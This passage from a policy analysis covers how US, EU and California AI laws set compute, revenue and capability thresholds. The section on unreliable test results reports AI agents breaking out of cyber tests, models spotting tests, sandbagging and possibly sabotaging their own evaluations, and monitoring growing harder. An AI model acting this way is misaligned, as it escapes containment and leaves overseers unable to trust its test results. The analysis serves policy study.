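The FRONTIER Act adds up spending over 36 months, including spending by affiliated companies. Its $1 billion threshold therefore averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and its $10 billion threshold averages about $3.3 billion a year. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily stop work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size.

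The bill lets a new Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending figures, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising the figures would help if growing budgets brought too many companies under the bill. If dangerous models became cheaper to build, the figures would need to be lowered, and only Congress could do that.

These tiers come from the July version and may change. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

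### Three hard cases

The designs lead to different results for companies whose size doesn't match the danger of their models. Suppose three developers have each trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and that this counts as very large under Anthropic's framework. The figures are invented.

| | Start-up with a very capable model | Retailer with a weak model | Foreign developer |
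|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $30 million | $80 billion, none from AI | $800 million from AI, $10 million of it in the US |
| Yearly AI research spending | $250 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| SB 53 | Basic duties | All duties | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Large tier |
| Anthropic's framework | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

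The start-up is the most worrying case. Under California's rules and the FRONTIER Act, regulators would at least learn that its model exists, but neither would require a safety framework or an audit. If the start-up had needed only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under any of the four. Lowering the revenue or spending thresholds wouldn't help much, because any threshold low enough to include this company would also include many harmless ones. The regulator needs another way to cover it, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model.

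The retailer's case shows the advantage of measuring spending rather than revenue. Under SB 53, the retailer has the same duties as a leading AI company because of its revenue from groceries. It can easily afford to comply, but if its model is harmless, compliance wastes its money and the time of the officials who read its reports.

The foreign developer's result depends on the table's use of worldwide revenue. If only American revenue counted, the company would face only basic duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and would fall outside Anthropic's framework. Worldwide revenue is the better measure of risk, since having customers elsewhere does not make a model safer. A regulator's influence, however, depends more on local revenue, because a company that earns $10 million in a country can leave rather than comply. If the company publishes its model's parameters, people there can keep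 using the model after it leaves. A developer abroad may also refuse to open its accounts, in which case officials would have to guess its research budget.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

Most of these designs combine several conditions. If a company has to meet all of them, the law covers fewer harmless companies and misses more dangerous ones. If any one is enough, the errors shift the other way. Suppose there are 20 developers, five of them dangerous:

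| Rule | Developers covered | Dangerous ones covered | Dangerous ones missed | Harmless ones covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Revenue alone | 10 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Compute and revenue | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Compute or revenue | 13 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Replacing "and" with "or" adds eight developers, three of them dangerous. Under the F ÷ B rule, the change is worthwhile if the duty costs less per developer than three-eighths of the harm it prevents at each dangerous one. A $10 million audit would have to prevent about $27 million of harm at each dangerous developer, but a $100,000 notice only about $270,000. "Or" is therefore better suited to cheap duties than to expensive ones, for which "and" is easier to defend.

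Joining the figures with "or" instead of "and" also makes the law harder to evade, because a developer has to stay below all of them rather than just one.

To protect small companies, legislators have mostly required developers to meet both a compute threshold and a financial one. California's vetoed SB 1047 originally used compute alone. Critics pointed out that the bill would cover more developers as computing became cheaper, so its sponsors added a condition that training must also have cost at least $100 million in compute. This addressed the concern about covering too many developers, but not the risk from dangerous models that were cheap to train.

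The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, which is hard to justify by either ability to pay or model capability. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, although it can afford an audit and may be using a very capable model internally. Anthropic's version would cover this laboratory because meeting either threshold is enough.

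Both proposals also require a very large model, which brings back the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. A company could spend $20 billion on research and escape every duty if each of its models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress could fix this by applying the framework and audit duties to any developer above the spending figure, whatever its compute, and keeping the compute threshold as a separate trigger for basic reports. This would add few companies, since hardly anyone spends that much on general-purpose AI without trying to reach the frontier.

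Utah's bill shows how requiring several conditions at once can make a duty depend on the wrong one. The bill would have required developers to have a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access, but only if the developer also met the compute and revenue conditions. A developer that had trained only smaller models would have needed no plan for a chatbot popular with teenagers, even though training compute has little to do with whether a chatbot is safe for a child.

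## Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is a trigger based on what a model is shown to do in tests. A start-up's efficient but dangerous model can fall below every threshold based on compute, users or money, while a retailer's harmless model exceeds several of them. Testing both models would distinguish the dangerous one from the harmless one.

Regulators care about compute because it tends to make models capable, and about capability because it lets people cause harm. A capability threshold measures capability directly, so it doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper, and nobody has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a larger model.

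Developers already set capability thresholds in their own safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company names in advance the capabilities that would be too risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it, the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. A company could set its threshold at, say, 15 points.

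A bill before Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, uses capability in a similar way. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, it would require reports on models that a company uses only internally, including any shown to be capable of materially speeding up or automating AI research. A threshold based on users or revenue would not identify such models.

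The harm a model does depends on its safeguards and who can use it, as well as on its capability. A model that can write attack software may be fairly safe if its safeguards work and only vetted customers can use it, while a weaker model that anyone can download may do more damage. Crossing a capability threshold is therefore a better reason to examine a model's safeguards than to ban the model.

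### The classified American benchmark

The United States adopted a capability threshold in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

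The consequences of being covered are formally voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. But developers can't opt out of the assessment itself (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the government might not tell them the result.

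There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). Secrecy also prevents a developer from training a model to fail those particular questions.

Hiding the threshold as well is harder to justify. Hickok objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists can't find out what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently, and that a company can hardly contest a decision whose basis it doesn't know. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that models could escape review if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part. The framework was due by August but was still unpublished in October,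 according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Other public evidence may also be disappearing. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing body, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

A dispute that June showed why publishing a threshold matters. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls, a power separate from the order, to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the decision followed claims that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it perform cybersecurity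 tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same tasks. With a published capability threshold, outsiders could have checked whether that was true and whether it mattered. Instead, Anthropic negotiated privately with the Commerce Department, which lifted the controls after 19 days.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that officials publish a compute or capability threshold, so that AI developers know whether to expect a review, but keep the detailed tests secret. Export-control rules have long included public cut-offs, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Doing the same for AI would preserve most of the security benefit and let companies plan.

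### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Most capability tests need a finished model, but a developer can measure much earlier how well a model predicts text, using a metric called perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare companies' models and set shared limits on development.

For every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

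log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws. If a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%, its log-perplexity is about 1.15. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero, so lower is better. The test text has to be new to the model, and OpenAI uses its own internal code.

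| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
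| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

The third column is e to the power of minus the log-perplexity, a kind of average. It rises by only ten percentage points from GPT-3.5 to the model that produced the mathematical results, so small improvements in prediction can accompany very large changes in ability.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would restrict what companies may build, rather than only trigger duties. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named no first limit and no date.

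Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a sixth of the operations, the compute count falls but the perplexity stays the same. A METR employee made a similar point in a personal comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
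- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.
- It leaves out progress made after the main training run, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, it removes only a fifth.

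Comparison is harder still because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Microsoft avoided this problem when it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it used OpenAI's test text and divided it into tokens the same way. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would remove the distortion for other companies too.

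Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December, in the article that disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The second drawback is that companies could game it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. For example, it might leave some kinds of code out of the main training run and train the model on them later.

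Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what models can do once all training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. IT之家 reports that he also wants outside auditors inside companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

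Pachocki and Kaplan would both use perplexity alongside other measurements, so they disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone. A company has much more reason to disguise its score if crossing the limit stops its work than if it only leads to more tests. Low perplexity is a reasonable ground for testing a model early, but high perplexity shouldn't exempt a model from testing.

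### Why test results are hard to rely on

Tests of a finished model come late and can be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In August 2026, the UK's AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and changed how it designs them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A threshold that applies only after a test can't ensure the test is safe, so containment duties need an earlier trigger.

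Results also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its software or the way people use it can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks. Fixed benchmarks also become less useful for setting cut-offs as models improve. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores can't go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A law covering models that score over 80% would have applied only to the most advanced models in 2023 but would now cover many ordinary ones.

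Good tests are expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers are struggling with the pace of development and the rising cost of compute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Even a large trial may not show whether a model is above or below a threshold. In the example with 200 novices, the model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with groups of that size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 31 points, a range that includes the 15-point threshold. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many people.

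The result also depends on how hard the testers try. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* (sshh) describes a score as the combined result of the model, its settings, the software around it and the marking method. If a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, testers who allow 10 attempts have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and those who allow 200 have a 98% chance. A capability threshold in a law therefore has to specify the testing effort as well as the score, or a developer can stay below it by testing with little effort.

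Testers' access to a model matters as much as their effort. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post from 2024, argued that outside testers with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later find with more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind had already let some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, which gives a much better idea of what a model could do if someone got past the filters.

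Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, known as sandbagging, either on human instructions or on its own.

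Test results can still be useful when a model knows it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test they are taking. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect, but models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

That study concerned behaviour, whereas a capability threshold depends on ability, which a model can hide but can't easily fake. If a model completes a simulated attack without cheating, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it too few attempts, or it may have held back. Passing the threshold is therefore strong evidence that a model needs safeguards, while staying below it is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

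*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. That source could become less useful. Monitors of AI agents read the same reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The IAPS paper also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to test them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own test.

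### Filtering first and testing second

Testing every model thoroughly would be too expensive. A staged trigger instead uses a cheap first test to decide which models get a more expensive and more accurate second one. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as the first filter in this way.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A thorough test costs $2 million, so testing every model costs $2 billion. A compute threshold selects 59 models, 9 dangerous and 50 harmless. Testing only those costs $118 million and leaves one dangerous model untested.

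Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the regulator prevents by finding a dangerous model. Assume for now that the thorough test is always right and that the filter costs almost nothing:

| Policy | Cost of tests | Dangerous models found | Best choice if finding one prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test none | $0 | 0 | Less than $13 million of harm |
| Filter, then test 59 | $118 million | 9 | $13 million to $1.88 billion |
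| Test all 1,000 | $2 billion | 10 | More than $1.88 billion |

Finding the first nine dangerous models costs $118 million, or about $13 million each. Testing the other 941 models would cost $1.88 billion and find only one more. If each discovery prevents $500 million of harm, finding the tenth model costs almost four times what it saves, even though the average cost of testing everything, $200 million per dangerous model found, looks reasonable.

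Real tests miss some dangerous models, which usually strengthens the case for filtering. If the $2 million test detects 80% of the dangerous models it is used on, the filtered policy finds 7.2 on average and testing everything finds 8. Suppose a $4 million test, with more attempts and deeper access, detects 95%. Using it on the 59 filtered models finds about 8.6, more than giving all 1,000 models the weaker test, and costs $236 million, less than an eighth as much.

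A regulator can also run a second cheap filter on the models that the first one excludes. An automated test at $50,000 per model would cost $47 million for all 941. If it had an 80% chance of flagging the dangerous model that the first filter missed, and also flagged 40 harmless ones, thorough tests of the flagged models would cost about $82 million more. Assuming again that the thorough test is always right, the extra stage is worth its cost if finding the dangerous model prevents more than about $161 million of harm. Thoroughly testing all 941 models would be justified only if it prevented more than $1.88 billion of harm.

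The trade is therefore acceptable if a missed model would do limited damage, or if the regulator has another good chance of finding it, for example through incident reports or a power to designate models below the threshold. It is much less acceptable if a missed model could do tens of billions of dollars of damage that thorough testing would have prevented. It is also worse if developers can predict what the filter will miss. Anthropic's disclosure suggests a compute filter of 10^26 operations could now exclude some of the most capable models, in which case the missed model may be among the most dangerous of the ten.

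A staged trigger also suits the American benchmark. A developer would use a public filter to determine when to submit a model, and the model's result on the classified test would then determine whether it is covered. Under De Mooy's proposal, officials could update the public filter as models change.

### How much harm justifies stopping a model

A capability threshold determines when closer oversight begins, while a threshold based on harm can determine when the government may stop a model. In September 2026, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to Mother Jones, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological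 weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. The figures match SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but in that law they mainly determine what a developer has to plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they would limit the government's power to intervene, so the government could be unable to stop a danger just below the threshold, even if everyone foresaw it.

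Mother Jones objects that officials could not act if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count. Mowshowitz calls the threshold much too high. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, which he says clearly deserved a report even though it caused neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage. According to Cimino, the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which partly addresses this objection. He also conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, and said that they would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other powers.

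Mowshowitz also objects to the procedure, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. He thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. He also worries that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The dispute over Fable 5 gives both some support, since the government acted within hours but never published its criteria.

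A line based only on the size of the harm also leaves out its probability. Suppose blocking a model for three months would cost its developer and customers $300 million. A 50% chance of $800 million in damage would justify the block, since the expected damage is $400 million, but the draft would not allow it. Damage of $50 billion is far above the draft's figure, but if its probability is 0.1%, the expected damage is only $50 million. Whether the government could block the model in this second case would depend on how a judge read "foreseeable" and "imminent".

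The threshold for requiring a report should be much lower than the threshold for blocking a model. If a report costs $50,000 and prevents even 1% of a $10 million loss, it saves twice its cost. Such reports would also help officials judge how likely a larger disaster is, which they must know to justify stopping a model.

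## Choosing and revising the compute number

Most of the laws in force that use a compute filter set it at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Many recent models fall between the two, so the choice determines whether their developers have frontier duties.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. The European Commission said the figure covered the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It considered extra duties for their providers reasonable because nobody yet understood such models well enough.

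The Commission published an impact assessment for the AI Act in April 2021. The Act then had no compute threshold and no special rules for general-purpose models, so the assessment did not weigh the costs and benefits of 10^25.

The American figure is slightly older. President Biden's order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, and it gave no reason for the number. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model of 2023 was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations. Four models were above the EU's threshold at the end of that year, but none was above the American one, so the American rule would apply only to future models.

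Later American lawmakers mostly copied 10^26. SB 53's findings state the goal of following the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but do not derive the number from it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, defends the metric by arguing that progress comes mostly from scaling, so frontier models are generally those that use the most compute. It also cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as in 2023. With Gemini Ultra as the 2023 baseline, that would be 5 × 10^27 operations, or 50 times the bill's threshold. Legislators could therefore have expected the largest models to far exceed the threshold within a year of the law taking effect.

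None of these texts compares the cost of the duties with the harm they would prevent at a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The EU at least gave a reason for its threshold, which was to cover a list of models that included GPT-4. But that list dates from 2023, and GPT-4 is no longer close to the frontier.

### Anthropic's figure and Sacks's objection

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 for a federal law that would apply only to developers that also meet a revenue or spending condition. The company based these criteria on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but did not publish a calculation.

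Kaplan's disclosure is the best argument for the lower figure, because a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised the 10^25 figure on 30 November, just after Anthropic's chief executive renewed the call for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports two objections. The first is that the figure is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, so it would cover developers of much weaker systems. The second is that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay to comply with rules meant for advanced AI, a cost that rich laboratories could afford more easily.

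The first objection is right about the largest models but misleading about the frontier as a whole, because a model can use far less compute than another without being much less capable. If some leading models take 10^27 operations to train and others take less than 10^26, then a threshold of 10^25 is 100 times below the first group and less than 10 times below the second.

The June proposal's size conditions exempt small developers, however much compute they use, so the second objection doesn't fit it. The Decoder likewise describes the rules as aimed at the top of the industry. Sacks's point applies better to the EU's AI Act, where the 10^25 threshold has no revenue or spending condition. The June proposal's size conditions could even give small developers a competitive advantage, since they would avoid a cost that their large rivals have to pay.

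The objection still has some merit, because Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and a later review could lower the revenue or spending figures. Congress could prevent this by writing the exemption for small developers into the statute and giving the agency no power to narrow it.

Large companies behind the frontier are a harder case. In September, Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quoted a post in which Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and should stop asking evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Anthropic's proposal covers a company that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and whose best model took 2 × 10^25 operations, but it would not if its line were at 10^26. Under the F ÷ B rule, the company should be covered if a large enough share of models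 like its best one are dangerous. The two sides need to argue about that share, but neither has offered an estimate of it.

### How many models each line covers

To forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold, Kumar and Manning first project the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two others: 3.4-fold from a detailed forecast, which gets three times the weight, and 6.3-fold from the growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as past years, when models within a factor of 10 of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

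For example, suppose developers use 10^27 operations in a year to train the models they release, and the largest model accounts for a fifth of that, 2 × 10^26. About 9 × 10^26 operations then go to models between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If those models average 6 × 10^25 each, there are 15 of them.

Kumar and Manning ran their model 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median for each year and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results.

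| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | Released that year, within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

The first two columns are running totals, so they include old models that hardly anyone still uses. But the number of new models above each threshold also rises every year. The last column stays almost flat because the largest model and the total compute grow together.

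The ranges contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted their model to data from those years. Later counts are a better test. In April 2025 Epoch AI, whose database they used, counted about 30 models above 10^25, two of them above 10^26. Six of the models above 10^25 had been added in the previous two months. At that pace there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, within the forecast range.

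The forecast for 10^26 is less certain. Epoch AI's counts depend partly on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which according to Kaplan have typically been too high for Claude. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 may have taken only 9 × 10^25. In that case the database would count it as above the threshold, though legally it is below. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into models close to the largest one. If they use better methods to train strong models with less compute, fewer models will pass 10^26 than the table shows. The database also over-represents well-known models, so its counts of models far below the largest one are probably too low. It omits developers' internal prototypes altogether.

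### What the duties cost

The cheapest duty is a report to the government. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed reporting rules to carry out Biden's order, but they never took effect. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies were above its thresholds and that answering its questions would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly $67,000 a year at an assumed $200 an hour.

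The EU's published cost estimates are for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. A study prepared for the assessment estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. None of these figures includes testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or protecting its parameters from theft.

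SB 53 probably adds little to what the leading companies already spend. According to its findings, the major developers publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them include the required report in the documents they already release with each model. A newcomer would have to create these documents from scratch. Anthropic's June proposal would require more, including risk reports every six months, an independent evaluator, regular tests of the company's security, and a yearly certificate of compliance.

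Stanford's AI Index estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $78 million at cloud prices, and that Gemini Ultra's cost about $191 million. Given the usual estimates of how much compute each model used, that is about $38 million per 10^25 operations. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. The table compares these prices with the cost of a report and the cost of a full package of tests, staff and outside review. The $5 million a year for the full package is an invented figure.

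| | Model at 10^25 | Model at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost at 2023 cloud prices | $38 million | $380 million |
| Training cost at $2 per chip-hour | $14 million | $139 million |
| A $67,000 report, as a share of the lower training cost | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| A $5 million package, as a share of the lower training cost | 36% | 3.6% |

Any developer that can afford to train either model can also afford the report. The package is a serious burden for a company whose main expense is a single training run at 10^25 FLOP, which supports Sacks's objection to a threshold without size conditions. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, the package would cost half a percent of that budget.

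Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts about 15 models released in 2026 between 10^25 and 10^26. If the package costs $5 million for each, lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 costs about $75 million a year. To be worthwhile for society, the lower line has to prevent at least that much harm a year on average. Size conditions would reduce both the cost and the harm prevented.

Some duties cost far more than paperwork and tests. Amodei's November outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The slower research during that wait could easily cost a leading laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars. A compute threshold that makes sense for requiring a $67,000 report is therefore very unlikely to make sense for requiring the wait.

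### Up or down

People who agree that a compute number is out of date can still disagree about which way to move it. If the number is meant to mark a fixed level of ability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to mark the frontier, it should rise as developers train larger models. Kumar and Manning cite growth in the compute of frontier models of four to five times a year. Starting from 10^26, the two goals lead to very different numbers:

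| Years later | To keep covering the same ability (sixfold efficiency gains a year) | To keep the same distance from the largest models (4.5-fold growth a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^27 |

After three years the thresholds differ by a factor of about 20,000. More data can't settle which is right, because they address different concerns. The risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon favours a falling threshold, since that model does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. A rising threshold makes sense if the worry is that nobody understands the newest models, because a model that outsiders have studied for two years needs less attention than it did at release.

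The EU's AI Act allows the thresholds to be raised or lowered. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. California's law tends to favour a threshold that follows the frontier. It calls for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", although its findings state that models behind the frontier may become dangerous too.

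### Who may change the number

In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which fills in or amends less essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. They can block the change but can't amend it. This process is much faster than passing a new law, so a developer planning a training run can't be sure that the current figure will still apply when the model is finished. It also gives companies a constant reason to lobby the Commission.

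California leaves changes to the compute threshold to its legislature. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry, government bodies and open-source developers. It must also consider how early and how easily a company can tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders can check. These are sensible tests of a metric, but the list includes neither the cost of the duties nor the harm they prevent. The department can and should consider both as part of the "recent evidence" it has to assess, because a threshold can be simple and verifiable but still be much too high or too low.

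A recommendation made in January 2027 would usually become law no earlier than January 2028. This gives developers at least a year's warning, but if efficiency improved sixfold in that year, a model of the same ability would need only a sixth of the compute by then.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this power as a way to keep the law responsive to new technology. Legislators replaced it with the yearly recommendations to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. Lobbying therefore had a large effect on which models the law will cover in future, without changing the number itself.

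California's vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with the approval of a new board. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo also favoured having a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to the draft of California's expert report. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes a similar power. Its test is 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

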